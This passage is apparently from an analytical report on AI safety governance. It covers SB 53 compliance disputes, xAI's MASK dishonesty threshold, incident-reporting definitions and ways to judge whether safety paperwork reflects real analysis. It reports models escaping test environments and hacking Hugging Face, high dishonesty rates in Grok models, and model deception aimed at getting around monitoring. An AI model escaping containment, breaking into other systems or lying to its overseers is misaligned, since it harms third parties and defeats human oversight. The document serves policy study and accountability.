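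But the case isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped the analysis. The company tested the model and published a rating that was likely to attract criticism. A company that cared only about how the form looked would have preferred a lower rating, although a high one also advertises a coding model's skill. The disagreement is over what OpenAI had to do after assigning the rating. A developer can avoid the burdensome duties a rating triggers by narrowing the rule attached to it, without changing the rating.

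OpenAI's governance framework contains no rule like the one in dispute, since none of its tiers automatically triggers particular safeguards. If OpenAI released the same model today, a watchdog would have to argue that OpenAI's measures weren't "appropriate", which is much harder to prove. There is no public evidence that OpenAI wrote the framework with this dispute in mind, and it had to write one for California and the EU anyway.

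### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for any of the three major models released since its governance framework came out in May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards contained evaluations under the Preparedness Framework but did not mention the tiers.

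OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the governance framework as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It did not explain why the tiers were missing.

Nolan and Forlini describe OpenAI's governance framework as a commitment to assign each new model a tier in all four risk categories and to take different measures for each tier. The framework commits OpenAI to less. It has no tiers for manipulation and no list of measures for each tier, and OpenAI writes that it uses tiers to estimate risk "where appropriate and practicable". Elsewhere, OpenAI states without that qualification that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, so a reader could fairly expect it to have considered the tiers before each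 release.

OpenAI promises in its framework to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but it doesn't promise to publish the tiers. Detailed test results could count as such details without naming a tier, so the missing tiers alone don't show that OpenAI broke a promise in the framework.

But SB 53 itself requires a public summary of the results. If OpenAI concluded that a model had reached Tier 2 for loss of control, the summary could hardly leave that out. OpenAI could answer that its ratings under the Preparedness Framework already summarise the results, since the law doesn't require a developer to use the same terms in both documents. No court has decided how much detail such a summary needs.

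OpenAI also treats California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report as the same document. It may have sent the tiers to the AI Office and left them out of its system cards. That would show it did the analysis, but a confidential report to the AI Office doesn't satisfy California's requirement to publish.

| What may have happened | Was the analysis missing? | What OpenAI may have breached |
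|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assigned tiers and didn't publish them | No | The duty to publish a summary of the results |
| OpenAI relied on its Preparedness Framework ratings instead of tiers | Only for risks that those ratings don't cover | Its commitment to review the tiers |
| Nobody assessed loss of control before release | Yes, for that risk | Its own framework, and possibly the duty to publish |

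The system card doesn't list a tier for cyberattacks, but OpenAI published its evaluation of Astra and rated the model "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. This rating means that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. The governance framework describes Tier 3 in similar terms. Adding "Tier 3" to the system card would have made the two documents easier to compare, but would have given readers little information about the danger.

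Loss of control is more worrying. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess this risk, so OpenAI's published ratings can't substitute for the missing tier. Two months before Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. Anyone assigning a tier would have had to consider what this meant for newer models, since one sign of Tier 2 is that a model can find and exploit gaps in monitoring. OpenAI may have done this work internally. Its general statement of confidence doesn't show whether it did, but a paragraph in the system card could have.

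OpenAI might respond that it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". That is a fair reason to attach a warning to a rating but a weaker reason to publish no rating, because the law requires a summary of the results and OpenAI can include its doubts in that summary.

The dispute may also be a side effect of OpenAI using one document to comply with two laws. The EU's Code requires tiers, while SB 53 only mentions them as an option, so OpenAI may have turned an EU requirement into a promise that California can enforce. Manipulation is an exception, because it isn't among SB 53's catastrophic risks. These are limited to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps create a CBRN weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

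OpenAI's replies suggest that its staff still do their risk assessments under the Preparedness Framework. If so, the governance framework probably displaces little analysis, because those staff hardly use it, but it may not prompt much either. This is a mild form of decoupling, and it leaves the state enforcing a different document from the one OpenAI bases its safety decisions on.

### Other developers

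Both disputes involve the same company and watchdog, but Gallagher also criticises other developers. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Deep Think's score on a test of abstract reasoning rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the new version ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch.

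Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days after the update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and so users had access to it for a week before Google published a report on it. Google's answer implies that the analysis existed and only its publication was late, if it was late at all. The case shows that when a report is due depends on what the developer counts as a new model.

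The Midas Project looks for cases where something seems wrong, so its findings can't show how often developers comply. A systematic comparison would be better evidence, but the main ones measure other things. *The International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to Gallagher's summary, it also found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and that outsiders had done little to assess compliance.

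*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Many elements were missing or too vague. These scores measure what companies wrote before SB 53 took effect. A company that scored 8% could still follow its framework perfectly, and it would have fewer promises to break than one that scored 34%. If the law leads companies to remove promises, their compliance could improve while their scores fall.

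The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison found that Anthropic's policy used capability thresholds to mark the limit of acceptable risk but did not explain how the company had defined them. Anthropic shared a more specific list of worrying CBRN capabilities only with selected organisations. This secrecy is reasonable because publishing the list could help an attacker, but it prevents most readers from judging whether Anthropic set the thresholds in the right place.

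These comparisons offer no basis for ranking developers by compliance. OpenAI may attract more complaints than its competitors partly because it published tiers that outsiders could look for in its system cards, while watchdogs have less to check when a company's framework is vaguer.

### Enforcement so far

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. After the Midas Project's first complaint, his office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early October 2026, neither of the project's complaints had led to a publicly known lawsuit or penalty.

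California has acted on a different matter, an incident at OpenAI. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta wants more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. The department also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

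*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. As in the EU, officials asked their most forceful questions after an alarming event.

The fines give developers little reason to worry about weak or missing entries. Gallagher notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. At that rate, the company earns $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, in about 26 minutes. If delaying a launch by a day cost it 2% of that day's revenue, it would lose more than the fine. The state could allege several violations at once, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over internal records.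 For companies of this size, those consequences probably matter more than the fine.

The state could also investigate what public documents can't show. It could ask OpenAI for its assessment of whether Astra might escape human control and check whether the company wrote it before the release. Employees would also know when it was written. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised report on these employees' disclosures.

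## Setting risk thresholds and defining reportable incidents

People can disagree at length about whether a model is safe enough to release, because the decision is a judgement. A risk threshold settles much of the disagreement in advance. The developer chooses a test and a limit, which turns the judgement into a field with two possible answers, above or below. Anyone who has the result can check the answer, and a manager who is impatient to launch can't easily persuade the safety team otherwise.

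A limit also makes tiny differences near it important and large differences elsewhere irrelevant. Suppose the company that sells recruitment software has decided not to release a version if older candidates rank lower in more than 60% of test pairs, and the latest result is 63%. The company can remove graduation dates from the data until the gap shrinks, which reduces the risk. It can change what it measures, for example by building pairs from applicants for a different kind of job. It can also argue that the rule doesn't apply, because the limit was for software that rejects people automatically and this version only sorts applications for a recruiter. Each response gets the product onto the market, but only the first is likely to help older applicants. The other two can be legitimate, since some tests are bad and some rules cover cases that nobody had in mind.

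Definitions of reportable incidents work much the same way, dividing events into those a developer has to report and those it can keep to itself. A developer that wants to avoid filing reports can prevent incidents, record them differently or argue that an event doesn't meet the definition.

### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, once had a limit that anyone could check. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, the company's criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

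*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced this test to measure whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Each item concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The tester asks the model about it neutrally several times to find out what the model believes. Separately, the tester gives the model a reason to state the opposite, for instance by asking for a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. A second language model extracts the claim from each answer, and software compares the claims. If they conflict, the answer given under pressure counts as a lie. A mistaken model that gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure counts as honest.

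A model that dodges the question under pressure, or has no stable belief, doesn't count as lying either. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard from the company that helped develop the test, such cases make up roughly 25–35% of responses. If the share were 30% and another 49% of responses were lies, the model would have lied in 70% of the cases where it committed to an answer and still met xAI's limit. A developer could also lower a model's lying rate by training it to be more evasive. The automated grading is also imperfect. It matched Ren and colleagues' hand labels 86.4% of the time in a sample of 150 examples.

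xAI used the limit to manage the risk of losing control of a model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That may go too far, because people can supervise an honest model more easily than a dishonest one. But a model that passes by lying 49% of the time is hardly reassuring.

The table lists the rates that xAI published for its models.

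| Model | Date of report | Version of the test | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | Original | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Original | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | Original | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | Original | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | Original | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | Original | 46% |
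| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | "Rectified" | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | "Rectified" | 1.90% |

Grok Code Fast 1 far exceeded xAI's limit six days after the company set it. In the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI said the result raised no "serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and didn't expect wide use as a general assistant. It suggested that the result was partly due to its safety training, which taught the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests.

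The framework has no exception for coding models, and xAI didn't claim one or mention the limit in the card. It also wrote there that people could use the model for general chat, which was why it ran MASK. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that acts on its own. An agent that edits files and then lies about what it changed could do more damage than a chatbot that writes a misleading press statement.

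But the 71.9% doesn't show how often the model misreports its own work, because MASK doesn't measure that kind of lie and xAI ran the test without the software that lets the model edit files and run commands. xAI could reasonably have argued that MASK was the wrong test for a coding agent and replaced it with a better one, but the card reports no other test of honesty.

xAI couldn't make the coding argument for Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model it released a few weeks later. Users can turn off the model's reasoning to get faster answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. xAI's rule didn't specify which mode had to pass. The company advised developers who needed truthful answers to keep reasoning on and add an instruction to be truthful. Adding a few sentences of instruction cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and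 54% without.

Instructing models not to deceive users was an easy way to reduce the risk, and xAI stated in its framework that it already did this. But in the card, xAI listed the instruction as a safeguard it had adopted and also wrote that the prompt it deployed with Grok 4 Fast contained no explicit instruction of this kind. Even with the instruction, the faster mode exceeded the limit.

xAI's other limit also left the test conditions open. It required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a filter meant to block such questions missed 3% of those on biology, but 20% when the user added text designed to get past it. The model might still have refused some of the questions that got through. The framework doesn't say whether the limit applies to ordinary questions, to attacks or to both.

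### A score just under the limit

Gallagher also points to Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49%, which her article calls an honesty rate but xAI reported as the share of dishonest answers. A result one point below a limit looks suspicious because a company that trained its model to barely pass would get one like it, but so would many companies that didn't. For example, if honest developers' scores were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, one in ten would fall between 48% and 50%.

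The score is also imprecise. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 52%. Scale Labs reports margins of error of about one to five points for models that score near 50%. Neither xAI nor its critics could tell from this result whether the model's true rate was above the limit.

Grok 4 had scored 43%, so the newer model was closer to the limit. xAI may have taken earlier versions of Grok 4.1 that failed and trained them further until one passed, but it has published no evidence of this. If the extra training made the model more honest, the limit would have worked as intended.

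A cluster of models just below the limit, with hardly any just above it, would be better evidence of gaming, but detecting one would take many more models than xAI has released. Gaming might also show up as a model doing much better on the 1,000 public questions than on the 500 the test's developers keep private. Scale Labs uses the private questions for its leaderboard partly to catch this.

The 49% result does show a weakness in the limit itself. The rise from 43% to 49% is larger than chance would normally produce, so Grok 4.1 Thinking was probably less honest than its predecessor on this test. A reader who checked only the limit would miss this decline, because both models passed. xAI wrote in the card that honesty training had reduced the rate at which Grok 4.1 lied, but that may be true only in comparison with the same model before that training.

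### Changing the test and dropping the limit

The much lower rates in 2026 come from different versions of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares the model's 27% on "a modified version" of MASK with Grok 4's 43% and concludes that the new model is significantly more honest. It doesn't explain the modification, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

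xAI did explain the next change. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company reported a rate on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a fair case for this. According to Scale Labs, about 15–25% of the prompts in most categories ask directly for a statement that contradicts the model's beliefs, as do around half of those on disinformation. A model that writes a false article on request may be obedient rather than deceitful, although the article could still mislead its readers.

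xAI could show how much the new grading matters by applying it to Grok 4.1's old answers. If the rate dropped from 49% to 2%, nearly all the apparent progress since then would be due to the grading. If it dropped only to 40%, the newer models would really be much more honest. xAI reported the new measure for Grok 4.5 alone. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which uses the company's newer name, does compare two models on the same measure. The rate nearly tripled from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, though it stayed below 2%.

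By then, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, no longer set a numerical limit on dishonesty. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which xAI wrote for SB 53 at the end of December, had repeated the MASK limit word for word, turning a voluntary promise into one that California could enforce. Under the 2026 framework, xAI promises to release a model only if it considers the risks acceptable, and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI described the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

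The enforceable limit was therefore in place for only six months. Grok 4.20 was the only model in the table released in that time. It scored 27%, well below the limit, so xAI probably didn't drop the rule to help that model comply. It may have concluded that MASK was a poor test, or that a precise promise carried too much legal risk. An overall judgement can include evidence that a single score omits, such as how a model behaves as a coding agent. But under that approach, no future result can breach xAI's framework as clearly as the 71.9% score did.

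### Deciding when an update needs new tests

Google's dispute with the Midas Project over the February 2026 update of its Deep Think reasoning mode was about the wording of a commitment rather than a numerical threshold. Google had promised new risk evaluations after any "material increase in performance", and the updated mode scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a test of abstract reasoning. Gallagher reports that Google first said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later said it had also done new ones.

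Google's first answer could be right, because a model can get better at the test's abstract puzzles without learning anything new about pathogens. But longer reasoning might also help the model plan a cyberattack, so an evaluation with less reasoning might underestimate the danger. Someone has to run new tests to find out. Google's second answer suggests that it ran them, but outsiders haven't seen the results.

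A reader could judge xAI's case just by comparing 71.9% with 50%. To judge Google's, the company and its critics would first have to agree on what counts as a "material" increase and whether a puzzle score is a suitable measure of it. A numerical threshold, such as a ten-point rise on any of five listed tests, would have settled whether Google had to do a new evaluation, but it would also have given Google a reason to care which tests were listed.

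### Pressure on the people who decide

A developer has the most reason to avoid crossing a threshold when the consequences are burdensome. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to apply specified safeguards or pause once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, later explained why Anthropic dropped this commitment. He said, as quoted by Gallagher, that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He also said he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

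His description of the pressure is good evidence, because he knew the policy from the inside and the admission doesn't flatter the company. His view of the decisions is harder to rely on, because he was defending the change and outsiders can't review most of the discussions behind them.

Both statements could be true, and a company's results could still be biased. Tests for dangerous capabilities can be ambiguous enough that reasonable people disagree. Suppose a company faces ten such cases, each with evenly balanced evidence, and decides every time that the model lacks the capability. Each decision is reasonable, but an impartial judge would reach the same ten answers only about once in a thousand tries. Nothing in Karnofsky's account suggests that this happened at Anthropic. To rule it out, an auditor would have to examine all the decisions together, because checking them one at a time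 would reveal nothing wrong.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher reports that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who fund frontier models wouldn't tolerate the lost returns.

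Dropping the commitment to pause may make Anthropic's assessments more candid, because employees can report a worrying capability more freely if the report doesn't stop the company's work. But such a report also does less to protect anyone. If crossing a threshold triggers nothing, a developer has little reason to misjudge its model, as Campbell's reasoning about voting figures would predict, but also little reason to invest in judging it well.

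### What SB 53 counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report to the state:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
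- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone has come to harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the event didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, though many people would call it a loss of control.

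The likely reason is that a computer break-in doesn't normally injure anyone, and the clause on loss of control requires death or injury. The clause on deception comes closer to applying, but someone would have to decide whether the models had deceived OpenAI or merely escaped, what the evaluation was designed to bring out, and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. One could argue that a model's ability to break out of one company and into another does show that greater risk.

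The developer is the first to decide whether an event is reportable. California's incident form has a field for why an event qualifies, but a developer that decides an event doesn't qualify files no form, so officials never see its reasons. Officials learned of this hack because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The EU's AI Office later had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there had been.

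### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. It would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

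The table compares SB 53 with OpenAI's proposed definition and with a broad rule that covers any loss of control or security failure, harmful or not. All entries except the state's view of the July hack are inferences from the wording.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposed definition | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test breaks into another company's systems and reads confidential data | No, judging by the state's view of the July hack | Yes | Yes |
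| A model leaves its test environment, but staff stop it before it reaches anyone else | Only if it deceived the developer and showed greater catastrophic risk | Unclear | Yes |
| A model deletes another company's files without reading them | Only if the damage is catastrophic | Probably not | Yes |
| A person steals a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's definition fits the July hack closely. Its best feature is the word "could", which allows for conduct that hasn't yet done any harm. But the definition might not cover a model that shut down a hospital's computers without touching confidential data, or one that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI. OpenAI's separate request on cybersecurity could help prevent the second kind of incident, but a duty to prevent incidents is separate from a duty to report them to the state.

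### Narrow and broad definitions

Other industries have more experience with this choice. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues examined American systems for reporting adverse events (both actual harm and near misses) in fields such as medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. They recommend starting with a narrow list of severe events, so that reports are more consistent and a small agency isn't overwhelmed by trivial ones. The US Food and Drug Administration took this approach with Sentinel, its system for monitoring medical products, and expanded it as it matured.

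Both narrow and broad definitions of a reportable incident can lead an agency to miss serious warnings. Suppose 20 events a year contain a serious warning, and the agency can investigate 100 reports. A narrow definition brings in 10 reports, of which 5 contain a warning. The agency investigates all 10 but misses the other 15 warnings because nobody reported them. A broad definition brings in 2,000 reports, including all 20 warnings. If the agency investigates 100 of these reports at random, it will find one warning on average.

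The broad definition is better only if the agency can pick out the important reports at more than five times the rate of chance. Fixed fields help with this sorting. If every report states whether the model reached an outside system and whether staff or an outsider first noticed the incident, software can rank the most alarming cases first. The fields don't have to capture the whole risk, because a person will investigate the reports that matter.

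Narrow reporting rules can also differ in what they cover. Gailmard and colleagues want developers to report severe events first, including security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior", even if no one is injured. The July hack would probably qualify. SB 53 is narrower because it mostly limits reporting to incidents that have caused physical harm or catastrophe. Because AI's worst outcomes haven't happened yet, such a rule may produce almost no reports, and that wouldn't show whether developers are careful or lucky. Constantin notes that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before the Hugging Face hack. A duty to report lesser failures might have given the state a warning, provided OpenAI had noticed them in time.

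Gailmard and colleagues see an advantage in incident reports over a company's own risk assessment, because an actual event triggers the report and leaves the company less discretion. The Hugging Face case shows that the definition of a reportable incident still leaves some discretion. Legislators can revise a definition as they learn. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times to add new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers. But such amendments tend to follow events that someone has already noticed, which is a problem if the law doesn't require anyone to report them.

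For less severe events, Gailmard and colleagues propose voluntary reports alongside the mandatory ones. They acknowledge that people under-report to voluntary systems, even when they have legal protection. In the United States, NASA runs a voluntary reporting system with the aviation regulator. People who report safety problems to it get some immunity from penalties, and the public sees only anonymised reports. An AI developer without such protection might worry that its account of a near miss would be used in a lawsuit.

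Copying the aviation rule would be risky, though. A pilot usually gains little from a mistake, while an AI company may have saved months by testing a model with weak containment. If reporting gave the company immunity, the company could keep the time it saved and avoid the penalty. A law could instead protect the employee who files the report and leave the company liable. Employees would then have more reason to report near misses, but managers might be less willing to let them.

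## Judging whether a completed form reflects real analysis

Outsiders may notice an incident before the developer reports it, but most of a safety file describes work that only the developer saw. A reviewer has to judge whether that work took place and whether it was any good. This is hard even for people close to the work, as the British military found with its Nimrod patrol aircraft.

### A safety case that missed the fire

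On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The EU's Model Report calls for a similar argument from AI developers to justify a model's remaining risk.

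BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role, according to *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's (2009) inquiry for the government. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000 (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a "tick-box" exercise that missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes other passages from the review.

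A reviewer who looked at the project's budget, length or number of organisations involved would have had no reason to worry. In his speech to the oil industry's *Piper 25* conference, Haddon-Cave said the project produced "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe". The real problem was that the people working on it already believed the aircraft was safe, so they had little reason to search for a leak. A finding that it was unsafe would also have disrupted a fleet already in service.

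The Nimrod case is strong evidence that a long and expensive document can contain very little analysis. It is weaker evidence that paperwork displaces analysis, because nobody knows whether the same people would have looked for fire risks if they hadn't had to write a safety case. Haddon-Cave also blamed reorganisation and funding cuts at the ministry for distracting people. Many of his 84 recommendations were meant to clarify responsibilities and simplify procedures.

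In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work, which is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries. The distinction fits the Nimrod failure, where the team did four years of safety work without removing the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

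The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists the four kinds of safety work that Rae and Provan distinguish. Social safety work affirms that people value safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the working environment. The post objects that safety is really about helping people tackle risk, not about any of these. The objection has some merit for AI. Filling in a compliance field is demonstrated safety work, and adding a safeguard to a model is close to physical safety work. But a test for dangerous capabilities doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds, and it makes nobody safer until someone acts on the result.

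Observation of safety staff supports part of the argument. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work, and often couldn't state an objective for their tasks. They had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organisations. An AI developer's safety researchers may be better placed, since some can change the model themselves.

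### What a ticked box can prove

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much an entry in a file should change a reviewer's mind. Call a file real if proper risk analysis lies behind it and empty if not. The reviewer starts with the odds that the file is real and multiplies them by

share of real files with the entry / share of empty files with the entry.

Suppose the reviewer starts at even odds, or a 50% chance that the analysis is real. All the percentages below are illustrative.

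| Entry | Real files that have it | Empty files that have it | Chance of real analysis if the entry is there | Chance if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ticked box for "process in place" | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| A documented decision that the analysis changed | 70% | 10% | 87.5% | 25% |

A ticked box provides almost no evidence of real analysis because nearly everyone ticks it. A blank box would be more informative, but only 3% of files have one. Twenty ticked boxes would raise the probability of real analysis to about 70% if each were independent evidence. But one employee can tick all twenty in a minute on the same assumption that everything is fine, in which case they provide little more evidence than one.

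A documented change of decision is much stronger evidence of real analysis, since few empty files contain one. That could change once developers learn that reviewers look for it. If half of all empty files described a postponed launch, finding such a description would raise the probability of real analysis to only 58%. The reviewer therefore has to check that the description is true.

The 25% in the last column depends on companies usually writing such decisions down. At a start-up with poor records, perhaps only 30% of real analyses leave a documented decision. If 10% of forms completed without real analysis also have one, a missing decision lowers the probability that the analysis was real only from 50% to 44%. A reviewer who applied the same standard to the start-up as to a large company would mistake poor record-keeping for evidence of poor safety work.

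### Six checks

A reviewer can combine several kinds of evidence by making six checks in order. Some checks need only public documents, while others need access granted by the developer or by law. The most useful records are usually those that staff made for their own use, such as test logs, bug reports and messages, because they weren't written to impress a reviewer. A developer that did the work but described it badly will usually have some of these records.

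The reviewer should first check that the analysis came before the decision. The company that sells recruitment software should have run its paired tests on the version it sold, and before it committed to a release. That commitment may come much earlier than the release date. If the company had already promised a customer delivery on 1 April, a test report from 28 March may have had little chance of changing anything. For frontier models, the decision that matters may be to let employees use a model internally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. An honest company with poor records may have run its tests in March but written the report in May. The report would then look like an afterthought, but the original logs would still have March dates.

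The reviewer next looks for a decision that the analysis changed, such as a delayed launch or a removed feature. Good analysis sometimes finds that a product is fine, so one release without a change isn't conclusive. With the numbers in the table, one such release lowers the probability of real analysis to 25%, and three in a row lower it to about 4%. That calculation treats the releases as independent, so its estimate is too low for a company whose product is harmless every time. The reviewer can also ask what result would have stopped the launch and whether anyone wrote that down beforehand. At a badly documented company, the reviewer may find that someone removed graduation dates from the data and described the change only as "clean-up". If two engineers, questioned separately, both explain that older candidates had ranked lower in a test, the analysis probably did change the product.

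For the third check, the reviewer picks one claim and traces it to the raw evidence. The company shouldn't choose the claim, since it would offer the one with the best support. If it reports that older candidates ranked lower in 57.5% of 400 pairs, its files should contain the pairs and both rankings, and the older candidate should be lower in 230 of them. The reviewer can then run some of the pairs through the software again, in case someone made up the results. An honest but disorganised company might have two spreadsheets, one showing 230 pairs and the other 226, and not know which run the report used, but it can still produce the applications and repeat the test.

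The fourth check is to look for results that went against the developer. Real testing sometimes produces unwelcome results, and someone who only wants the file to look good has little reason to include them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms in that period and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewer should judge a developer's candour separately from its safeguards, because a disclosure like this is good evidence of candid reporting even though it reveals a gap in the safeguards.

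Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave Anthropic credit for such disclosures, provided that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Admissions cannot rule out such omissions, and a developer could admit small faults to make readers less suspicious about large ones. But a file without bad results does not prove that the company is hiding them, since staff may have recorded failures in a bug tracker and put only the final, successful run in the report. The reviewer should therefore ask for the failed runs.

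The fifth check compares the document a company wrote for the law with what its staff do. OpenAI and Anthropic each also keep a voluntary safety policy, so a reviewer should ask the people who approved a release which thresholds they used. A company's safety work may be worse or better than the legal document suggests. One company may describe weekly monitoring that nobody carries out, while another may have replaced an easy test with a harder one and forgotten to update the document. The second company might still have broken SB 53 by departing from its published framework.

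The last check is for risks the developer left out. Before opening the file, the reviewer should list ways the system could cause harm, because the file's headings will otherwise shape the list. Complaints and past incidents are a good place to start. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that earlier incidents and warning signs were potentially relevant to the lost Nimrod, and a reviewer who began with those might have noticed what the safety case lacked. At the recruitment company, the list might include harm to applicants who took years off to care for a relative. An honest developer may have considered this risk and dismissed it without writing anything down, but its staff should be able to explain in some detail why they dismissed it when asked.

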